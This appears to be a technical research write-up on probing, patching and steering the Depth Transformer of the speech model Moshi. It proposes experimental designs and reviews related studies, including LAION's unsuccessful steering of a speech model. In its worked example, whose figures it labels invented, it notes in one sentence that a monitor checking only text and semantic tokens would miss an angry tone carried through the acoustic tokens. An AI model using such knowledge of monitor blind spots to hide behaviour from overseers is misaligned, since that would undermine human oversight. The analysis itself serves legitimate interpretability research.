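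Later codebooks can attend to the hidden states of earlier ones, so the loss for codebook 5 also trains the layers that process codebook 2. These layers may prepare information that only later codebooks use, and a researcher who probes them will probably find some of it. This preparation can't extend to the next frame.

Reinforcement learning weakens the argument about tokens. It rewards the model's own output, so a token that helps a later computation can become more likely. If the training of Moshi-RL or PersonaPlex-RL updated the Depth Transformer, those models would need a separate check.

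The Depth Transformer also has more weights than its six layers suggest, because each layer has a separate set for each of eight codebooks. Each set includes four attention matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 weights and, with the feed-forward width in Hugging Face's documentation, totals about 12.8 million weights. Across all layers and codebooks, that makes 617 million, compared with 6.6 billion in the backbone's layers. Both networks use each of these weights once per frame, so the Depth Transformer's layers perform about 9% as many multiplications as the backbone's.

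The file sizes Défossez and colleagues give for their uncompressed models support this count. The model with eight audio tokens per step is 15.24 GB, and the one with sixteen is 16.74 GB. At two bytes per weight, the difference is 750 million weights. Eight more sets of layers, with their projections, embeddings and output layers, would add 751 million. The match is also good evidence that each codebook in the trained model has its own layers.

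### Directions of z_s that have no effect

At least 3,072 independent directions of z_s have no direct effect on a given codebook's input, because the projection matrix P_q maps them to zero. For any such direction v, P_q · (z_s + v) = P_q · z_s. These directions form the null space of P_q, which a researcher can compute from the weights without running Moshi.

For later codebooks, one matrix isn't enough to establish that a direction has no effect. Codebook 2 can attend to the hidden states of codebook 1, which depend on P₁ · z_s. A direction is certain to leave codebook 2 unchanged only if both P₁ and P₂ map it to zero. The general test is to stack the matrices P₁ to P_q and find the null space of the stack:

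| Codebook | Directions of z_s that can have an effect | Directions certain to have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (semantic) | At most 1,024 | At least 3,072 |
| 2 | At most 2,048 | At least 2,048 |
| 3 | At most 3,072 | At least 1,024 |
| 4 to 8 | At most 4,096 | Possibly none |

These counts assume that the tokens stay the same. Moving z_s along a direction in the null space of P₁ can still change the text token, because the text head uses all of z_s. The text token then affects everything after it.

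The counts also require a separate matrix for each codebook, which Kyutai's code makes optional. In *Adding LoRA support (#249)*, the setting `depformer_multi_linear` selects a different projection for each codebook, and without it all of them share the first matrix. With the PyTorch model loaded as `lm`, a few lines show how many directions can have an effect:

```python
P = [layer.weight.float() for layer in lm.depformer_in]
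print(len(P))  # 8 if every codebook has its own projection
for q in range(1, len(P) + 1):
    s = torch.linalg.svdvals(torch.cat(P[:q]))
    print(q, (s > 1e-3 * s[0]).sum().item())
```

The code counts the singular values that are not close to zero. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix stretches one direction. The cut-off of a thousandth is arbitrary, so the values are worth plotting. A trained matrix usually has many small singular values, and their directions have very little effect even though they are not strictly in the null space.

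This analysis is most useful for the semantic token, which z_s can affect only through the text token and the 1,024 numbers of P₁ · z_s. To check whether a property could affect Moshi's next speech sound directly, a researcher can train the same probe on P₁ · z_s and on the part of z_s that P₁ maps to zero. If only the second probe works, the property is in z_s, but the semantic token can depend on it only through the text token.

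A quicker check, which needs no second probe, is to subtract the average z_s for calm users from the average for angry users and calculate how much of the difference's squared length lies outside the null space of P₁. For a random direction, the expected share is 1,024/4,096, or 25%. A share of 60% would suggest that training has made the difference available to the semantic token, while a share of 2% would suggest that training has kept the difference away from that token.

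So a probe on z_s can also make the opposite error of finding information that the Depth Transformer can't use for a given codebook. Changing z_s along a direction that the Depth Transformer can't use for the semantic codebook has no effect on the semantic token as long as the text token stays the same. That null result follows from the weights and doesn't show whether the information matters elsewhere.

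### What the Depth Transformer adds to prediction

Défossez and colleagues tested how much the Depth Transformer contributes in practice by replacing it with eight separate output layers, or heads. Each head predicted one codebook directly from the backbone's output, without access to the tokens the other heads chose. All four models in the comparison started from Helium and trained on audio.

| Delay of codebooks 1 to 8, in steps | Theoretical latency | Perplexity, separate heads | Perplexity, Depth Transformer | Difference |
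|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 640 ms | 42.2 | 40.3 | 0.5 bits a frame |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 240 ms | 135.4 | 36.8 | 15 bits a frame |

The last column converts perplexity to bits, assuming perplexity was computed from the average loss over all tokens. Perplexities are comparable only within a row, because the delay affects how hard the prediction is, so the drop from 40.3 to 36.8 doesn't mean the shorter delay is better.

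With the long delay, the tokens produced at each step all belong to different frames: step 50 produces codebook 1 of frame 50, codebook 2 of frame 49, and so on to codebook 8 of frame 43. When the model predicts codebook 5 of frame 46, codebooks 1 to 4 of that frame were produced at earlier steps, and all 32 layers of the backbone have processed them. The backbone therefore fits the codebooks of a frame to one another, which leaves very little for the Depth Transformer to compute.

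The short delay puts seven acoustic tokens of one frame into the same step. The backbone has already processed that frame's semantic token but none of the seven acoustic ones. Suppose the tokens for codebooks 2 and 3 must be either (88, 1930) or (412, 77), with equal probability. Separate heads need one bit for each codebook, and half of the pairs they draw are neither of the two valid pairs. The Depth Transformer needs one bit for codebook 2 and none for codebook 3, because the first token determines the second. The 15 bits per frame are largely the sum of such reductions.

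Some of the 15 bits could instead come from the six nonlinear layers that the Depth Transformer applies to z_s, since each head is only linear. But if these layers helped mainly by extracting complicated functions of z_s, they should also have helped with the long delay, where the gain was only half a bit. This suggests that the Depth Transformer mainly coordinates the tokens of one step.

That conclusion applies less directly to the released Moshi. Training with linear heads forces the backbone to make everything the heads need linearly decodable. The long-delay result shows that a backbone can do this with hardly any loss, but Moshi's backbone was trained with the Depth Transformer, so it never had to do this. The released model also uses a delay of one step, which this comparison didn't include. Its seven acoustic tokens still belong to one frame, so the Depth Transformer should be about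 as important as it is with a delay of two.

In a second series of models, all with the small network, the Depth Transformer benefited when the backbone did some of its computation. On Défossez and colleagues' transcript test, the average negative log-likelihood fell from 4.36 with no acoustic delay to 4.12 with a delay of one step and 4.09 with two. So most of the benefit comes from letting the backbone process the semantic token once before the model chooses the matching acoustic tokens.

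Giving each codebook its own parameters improved the score from 3.75 to 3.65 (lower is better). This gave the Depth Transformer's layers eight times as many parameters, but the improvement was less than a third of that from weighting the semantic token 100-fold. The score is an indirect measure because it depends on transcripts from Whisper. Clearer pronunciation would improve the transcripts even if the model's choice of words had not improved, so the result doesn't establish that the Depth Transformer contributes to that choice.

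### How much precision it needs

When Défossez and colleagues compressed Moshi, they also tested a version that kept only the Depth Transformer's weights in high precision. This didn't significantly improve the audio, and they call the module "reasonably robust to quantization". They give no separate figures for that version. With both networks compressed to three bits, the share of audio windows without faults fell to 80.7% or 62.7%, depending on the setting.

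The finding is weak evidence against a long, delicate computation in the Depth Transformer, because rounding errors would build up over many steps. It is weak because if the compressed backbone already produces a damaged z_s, a precise Depth Transformer can't repair it. Compressing only the Depth Transformer and measuring how much the audio logits change would be more informative.

The loss of knowledge with four-bit weights, as measured by MMLU, must come from the backbone or the text head. MMLU uses only text tokens, so the Depth Transformer plays no part in the score.

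### Other ways to divide the work

Results from other speech models apply to Moshi only where the division of work is the same. In Sesame's CSM, a speech generator that also uses Mimi, the backbone predicts the first codebook and a smaller decoder predicts the rest. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, the network that produces speech similarly predicts the first codebook, and a small module predicts the others. In both models, a linear layer turns the larger network's output into scores for the first audio token, so researchers can apply the logit lens to that token.

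Moshi's backbone directly predicts only text, while the Depth Transformer predicts the semantic token. Even if a linear probe on CSM's backbone could predict the next speech sound almost perfectly, the same probe might do worse on Moshi. The information-flow argument still applies to any model whose small network starts afresh in each frame and receives only the backbone's output and that frame's tokens.

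Llama-Mimi puts Mimi's tokens into one long sequence for a single transformer. Every audio token passes through the same layers, so there is no separate module after the backbone for a probe to miss. But later tokens can attend to the hidden states of earlier ones, so the model can carry the results of its acoustic computation into later frames without putting them into tokens. In Moshi, anything the Depth Transformer computes in one frame but doesn't express in its eight tokens is unavailable in the next frame.

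## Measuring what the Depth Transformer adds

The architecture limits what information about the conversation reaches the Depth Transformer, but measuring how much its layers contribute requires an experiment. No published study seems to have probed or patched those layers in Moshi. The closest evidence comes from Défossez and colleagues, who compared the Depth Transformer with separate output heads but measured prediction error and didn't examine hidden states. The released weights are enough to run the experiment, which involves recording the hidden states, comparing probes on them, and changing tokens and vectors within a frame.

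### Recording by frame, codebook and layer

Let d(s, q, ℓ) be the output of layer ℓ of the Depth Transformer at step s, when it computes the token for codebook q. Six layers and eight codebooks give 48 such vectors per frame, each with 1,024 numbers. Saving all of them in 16-bit precision takes 4.4 GB per hour of conversation. Saving only z_s and the nine tokens takes about 0.37 GB, and a researcher can recompute the vectors from these. Hugging Face's documentation describes the Depth Transformer as a separate decoder, so it can run alone on the saved data, and its logits should match those from the original run.

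Each codebook has its own weights, so every combination of codebook and layer needs its own probe, for a total of 48 probes per property. As with the backbone's layers, the researcher should choose the best combination on one set of conversations and report its score on another.

Because of the acoustic delay, labels that change quickly, such as pitch, have to shift by one frame between codebook 1 and the other seven.

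### Five probes for one property

For codebook q, let t be the text token and the audio tokens Moshi has already chosen in this step. The probes receive each token's embedding from the Depth Transformer's own tables.

| Probe | Input | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A | t | One hidden layer |
| B | z_s | Linear |
| C | z_s | One hidden layer |
| D | d(s, q, ℓ) | Linear |
| E | z_s and t | One hidden layer |

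If D beats B, the Depth Transformer appears to have added something, but this gap alone has several possible causes. The other probes help to separate them:

- **C beats B.** The context vector contains the property in a form that a linear probe can't read. If D does about as well as C, the Depth Transformer has made that information easier to read.
- **E beats C.** The chosen tokens add something that C couldn't find in z_s. This is usually a choice made by sampling.
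- **D beats E.** Probe E is too weak or has too little training data. The state d is a function of z_s and t, so a good enough probe on those two could imitate the Depth Transformer and match D.
- **A does as well as D.** The tokens already express the property, and the hidden states reveal nothing that the output doesn't.

A gap between C and E can arise because sampling added information that z_s lacks, or because the Depth Transformer computed a complicated function of z_s that C misses and expressed the result in a token that E can read. To distinguish these, the researcher can restart Moshi from the same saved state with 20 random seeds. If the property comes out the same every time, z_s had probably determined it and C was too weak. If it comes out one way 12 times and the other way 8 times, no probe on z_s can be expected to predict that case much better than 60% of the time. For facts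 about the conversation so far, the tokens can't add information to z_s, so a gap between C and E always points to a weak probe.

A larger probe isn't always a stronger one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied small networks trained on formal tasks. In one model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.969 and a linear probe scored 0.961, but in another model the probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525 and the linear one 0.560. C and E are therefore worth training at several widths and with different amounts of data.

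### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information can't express what it means for information to become easier to read, because no computation on z_s can increase it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a version that depends on the reader. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about Y after the best probe f in V has received X is

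H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

where f[x](y) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of the best guess without X. If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same Shannon information about an opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the code can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about linear probes, for which a property encoded in a highly nonlinear form has low usable information.

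In the earlier example, where Moshi's pitch depends on the product of two features, the context vector contains one bit of information about the pitch, but a linear probe on that vector can use none of it. If the Depth Transformer stores the product in one direction, a linear probe on its states can use the whole bit.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting B's score from D's is a poor measure of what the Depth Transformer adds, even apart from sampling. Suppose z_s makes shouting easy to detect, while d makes only cold, quiet anger easy to detect. If shouting is more common, D scores lower than B, even though d makes quiet anger easier to detect than z_s does.

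Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this problem by giving the baseline to both probes. For a baseline B and a representation φ(X), they compute

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance, the brackets join two vectors, and zeros take the place of the missing one. With the negative cross-entropy loss as Perf, this estimates the conditional usable information:

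I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

In ELMo, an older language model, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the word embedding for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So half of the apparent decline arose because information already available from the word alone was harder to extract from the second layer than from the first.

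For Moshi, the baseline should contain everything that goes into the state:

Perf([z_s; t; d]) − Perf([z_s; t; 0])

This comparison, made with linear probes, is probably the best single measure of what the Depth Transformer adds. Both probes receive the sampled tokens, so the draws can't explain a difference between them. The state is a function of the other two inputs, so it adds no Shannon information to them. Apart from estimation error, a positive result must mean that the layers have made information more usable.

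This may not be due to training, however, because even a network with random weights computes new nonlinear functions of its input, and some of these can help a linear probe. Repeating the measurement on a Depth Transformer with random weights gives a baseline for this effect.

### Control tasks and their limits

A probe with many parameters can also learn a task by memorising its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the probe to predict it. Such labels have no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorise them. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity. These are their results for parts of speech in ELMo:

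| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by randomly switching off units, didn't reliably help.

A researcher could build a control task for Moshi by giving each of the 2,048 semantic tokens a random label and assigning each frame its token's label. From codebook 2 onwards, the Depth Transformer receives that token directly, so even a linear probe on its states may do well on the task. High accuracy would therefore be weak evidence of the probe's capacity to memorise.

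*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection in general terms. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. That score suggested the method was unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't encode the information needed for random labels. Selectivity is therefore useful for comparing probes of different sizes on the same Moshi states, but not for comparing z_s with the Depth Transformer.

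### Changing tokens and vectors within a frame

Whether the Depth Transformer uses the information that a probe finds is a question for interventions. The text token and the context vector can be separated by crossing them. Suppose Moshi starts its answer with "Yes" in one run and "No" in another. The researcher runs the Depth Transformer on all four combinations:

| | Text token "Yes" | Text token "No" |
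|---|---|---|
| **z_s from the "Yes" run** | Original run | Text token swapped |
| **z_s from the "No" run** | Context vector patched | Original run |

For each cell, the researcher computes the probabilities of all 2,048 semantic tokens without sampling. The two cells in each column will have similar probabilities if the text token determines the first sound, while the cells in each row will if the context vector determines it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Nishi used to compare real and muted requests, can measure this similarity.

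This tests only the first frame of a word. During the rest of the word, row 1 often contains PAD, and the word's identity then has to reach the Depth Transformer through z_s. To test the whole word, the researcher can change the text token in the Depth Transformer's input but leave the original in the backbone's cache, then do the reverse, and let Moshi continue each time. If only the change to the cache alters the rest of the word, the backbone supplies that part.

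Patching z_s to change the tone of voice from calm to angry is informative if the patch replaces z_s only where it is used to predict codebooks 2 to 8 and keeps the calm run's semantic token. Replacing z_s everywhere is only useful for checking the code. If the two runs have the same text token, the Depth Transformer then gets exactly the inputs it had in the angry run, so it must compute the same probabilities, whatever it has learned.

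The opposite test changes only the semantic token. Défossez and colleagues explain that, in earlier work, delays like Moshi's acoustic delay made the tokens within a step less dependent on each other. A new semantic token may therefore have little effect until the next step.

| Change | Held fixed | If the first explanation is right | If the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the text token | z_s | The text token sets the first sound, so the semantic probabilities follow the new word | The context vector sets it, so they barely change |
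| Patch z_s from a run with another answer | Text token | The text token sets the first sound, so the probabilities barely change | The context vector sets it, so they follow the other answer |
| Patch angry z_s into codebooks 2 to 8 | Text and semantic tokens | z_s supplies the tone directly, so the acoustic tokens change towards anger | The semantic token carries the tone, so the acoustic tokens hardly change |
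| Swap the semantic token | z_s and text token | The backbone fits sound to it, so the acoustic tokens change mainly in the next step | The Depth Transformer does the fitting, so they change in the same step |

Swapping the token from codebook 2 is a good positive control. Codebooks 2 to 8 describe the same frame, so the predictions for codebooks 3 to 8 should change immediately. If they don't, the intervention probably isn't reaching the network.

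### An angry voice, with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know where Moshi's angry tone comes from. In 400 conversations, they ask Moshi to say the same sentences in an angry voice and in a calm one. They force the same text row in both versions, including the PAD and EPAD tokens, so the words start at the same steps and the text carries no information about the tone. Because Moshi may ignore the request, listeners label each spoken sentence as angry or calm. They label half of the sentences angry.

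All of the numbers in this example are invented. At codebook 5 and layer 4, the probes reach these accuracies on new conversations:

| Probe | Input | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chosen tokens | 58% |
| B | z_s, linear | 66% |
| C | z_s, one hidden layer | 79% |
| D | Depth Transformer state, linear | 84% |
| E | z_s and chosen tokens, one hidden layer | 85% |

The 18-point gap between B and D overstates the Depth Transformer's contribution, because C recovers 13 of those points from z_s alone. Most of the information was therefore already in z_s in a nonlinear form. Adding the tokens gives E another 6 points, which might come from sampling. E does as well as D, so there is no sign that E is too weak.

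The researcher then restarts Moshi 20 times from each of 100 saved states where C was wrong and E was right. If the tone varies between restarts for 80 of the states, sampling explains most of the 6 points. If it varies for only 10, C failed to detect something that z_s had already determined.

For the conditional measure, a linear probe on z_s and the tokens has a loss of 0.82 bits. Adding the Depth Transformer's state lowers the loss to 0.58 bits, so the Depth Transformer adds 0.24 bits of linearly usable information. With random weights it adds 0.05 bits, so about 0.19 bits depend on training.

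If C instead stayed at 66% and E reached 85%, the tone would depend mostly on the draws. If E reached only 72% and D still reached 84%, the first step would be to improve E.

The interventions test whether this information affects the sound. Listeners call 8% of the calm sentences angry. This rises to 61% when codebooks 2 to 8 use the angry run's z_s at every step and the semantic tokens still come from the calm run. Using z_s from a different calm run gives 11%, so the patching itself doesn't make the speech sound angry. Forcing the angry run's semantic tokens while keeping the calm z_s gives 19%. These results would mean that most of the anger goes straight from z_s to the acoustic tokens, and that a monitor checking only text and semantic tokens would miss it.

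### How the measurements can mislead

**The probe may read the codebook index.** A probe trained on the pooled states of all eight codebooks may score well on a property whose frequency differs between them, such as whether Moshi drew its most likely token, just by recognising which codebook each state came from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for the same problem with positions in a chain of reasoning. The first gives every state at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recognise positions. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the paper's main results beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other. In Moshi, codebooks take the place of positions. Training a separate probe for each codebook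 avoids most of the problem.

Sampling noise may look like an effect because two runs of Moshi will diverge by chance. Comparing one patched run with one unpatched run therefore shows very little. Reusing the same random numbers helps only until the first token differs. For single frames, comparing probabilities is better than comparing sampled tokens. For whole sentences, the researcher needs many patched and unpatched runs, including pairs of unpatched runs that differ only in their random seed.

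**The patched state may be unlike anything Moshi produces.** A context vector from a "Yes" run combined with the text token "No" is an unusual input, so the network's response may not reflect its normal behaviour. Moshi creates milder conflicts of this kind when it draws an unlikely text token, and the result would be more credible if the crossed runs agreed with these natural cases. Adding an artificial direction to a hidden state carries more of this risk than copying in a real state.

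### LAION's probes worked and its steering failed

*What is written in the activations* (2026) is a detailed example of that risk. It describes how LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets and models, probed and steered a speech model in August 2026. The comparison with Moshi depends on whether that model also has a second network that works within each frame.

According to LAION's *Directing a speech model*, the model descends from MOSS-TTS-Local-Transformer-v1.5, a speech synthesiser with 12 codebooks. LMSYS's *MOSS-TTS Local Transformer v1.5 on SGLang-Omni* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter backbone and a loop that samples the 12 tokens within each frame. OpenMOSS's *MOSS TTS Local Transformer* calls the small network a depth transformer, and the *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) credits Moshi's RQ-Transformer as its inspiration.

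The model also differs from Moshi in important ways. Its small network has one layer, compared with Moshi's six. The technical report describes an earlier 32-codebook version, in which the backbone's vector enters the small network only once per frame and there is no acoustic delay. The model generates speech from a script and receives no user audio. LAION recorded the small network only at its first position in each frame, so the study can't compare codebooks.

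LAION ran the model over real recordings with teacher forcing and averaged its states over at most eight seconds near the end of each clip. Probes then predicted ratings of the voice from these averages. The scores are R², the share of the variation in ratings that a probe explains. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data.

| Property | Best of 36 layers | One-hidden-layer or deeper probe | Linear probe | Speaker, language and length only |
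|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 voice qualities, such as pace and breathiness | 12 | 0.816 | 0.764 | 0.204 |
| How genuine the speech sounds | 23 | 0.669 | 0.600 | 0.197 |
| How well sighs and laughs blend in | 22 | 0.497 | 0.430 | 0.105 |
| 40 emotions | 20 | 0.433 | 0.414 | 0.051 |

This ordering was stable. In a second set of recordings, voice quality again peaked at layer 12, with almost the same score. Emotion was harder to read, and its score fell from 0.433 at layer 20 to 0.262 in the vector that goes to the small network. That drop could mean that the information is gone or that it has become harder to read. LAION notes that the small network may not need a linearly readable copy. Applying the five-probe comparison at each codebook could help distinguish the two possibilities.

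For steering, LAION took the average state of clips with a strong emotion, subtracted the average for clips with little of it, and added the resulting direction v to the state h while the model generated speech:

h ← h + α · (v / |v|) · |h|

At α = 0.5, the addition is half as long as the state. The word error rate can exceed 1 because a transcript can contain more errors than the script has words. The emotion score is a percentile within LAION's collection of recordings.

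| Direction | Where added | α | Word error rate | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.094 | 0.458 |
| Emotion | Layer 20 | 0.5 | 1.139 | 0.422 |
| Emotion | Layer 20 | 1 | 1.082 | 0.362 |
| Random | Layer 20 | 0.5 | 0.949 | 0.369 |
| Random | Layer 20 | 1 | 2.065 | 0.398 |
| Emotion | Small network, first position | 1 | 0.863 | 0.375 |
| "Quality" | Layer 22 | 2 | 1.030 | 0.548 |

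Steering made the speech unintelligible at every strength and no more emotional than a random direction could. The last row looks successful only if the words are ignored. The scoring system also gave this audio perfect marks for genuineness, although its raw genuineness score was 1.31 out of 6 and its length was wrong by almost 14 seconds.

LAION offers four possible explanations and has tested none of them conclusively:

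- An average over several seconds may not correspond to any state that the model has in a single frame.
- The directions came from recordings, while the steering took place during free generation.
- Small changes to audio tokens may ruin speech more easily than similar changes ruin text. LAION thinks this is the most likely to be decisive.
- The emotion directions point away from recording quality, with a cosine of −0.75 at layer 20 and −0.954 in the small network. Removing the quality component didn't rescue the speech, so this can't be the whole explanation.

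The strength of the steering may also matter, since LAION tested nothing between 0 and 0.5. Chang and colleagues improved Moshi's replies by steering its backbone for only three steps, so the failure doesn't show that speech models can't be steered. It does show that a probe can score well even if its direction isn't safe to add. In Moshi, a researcher could start by adding a vector no larger than the measured difference between the average angry and calm states, apply it for a single frame, and transcribe the result before asking anyone whether it sounds angry.
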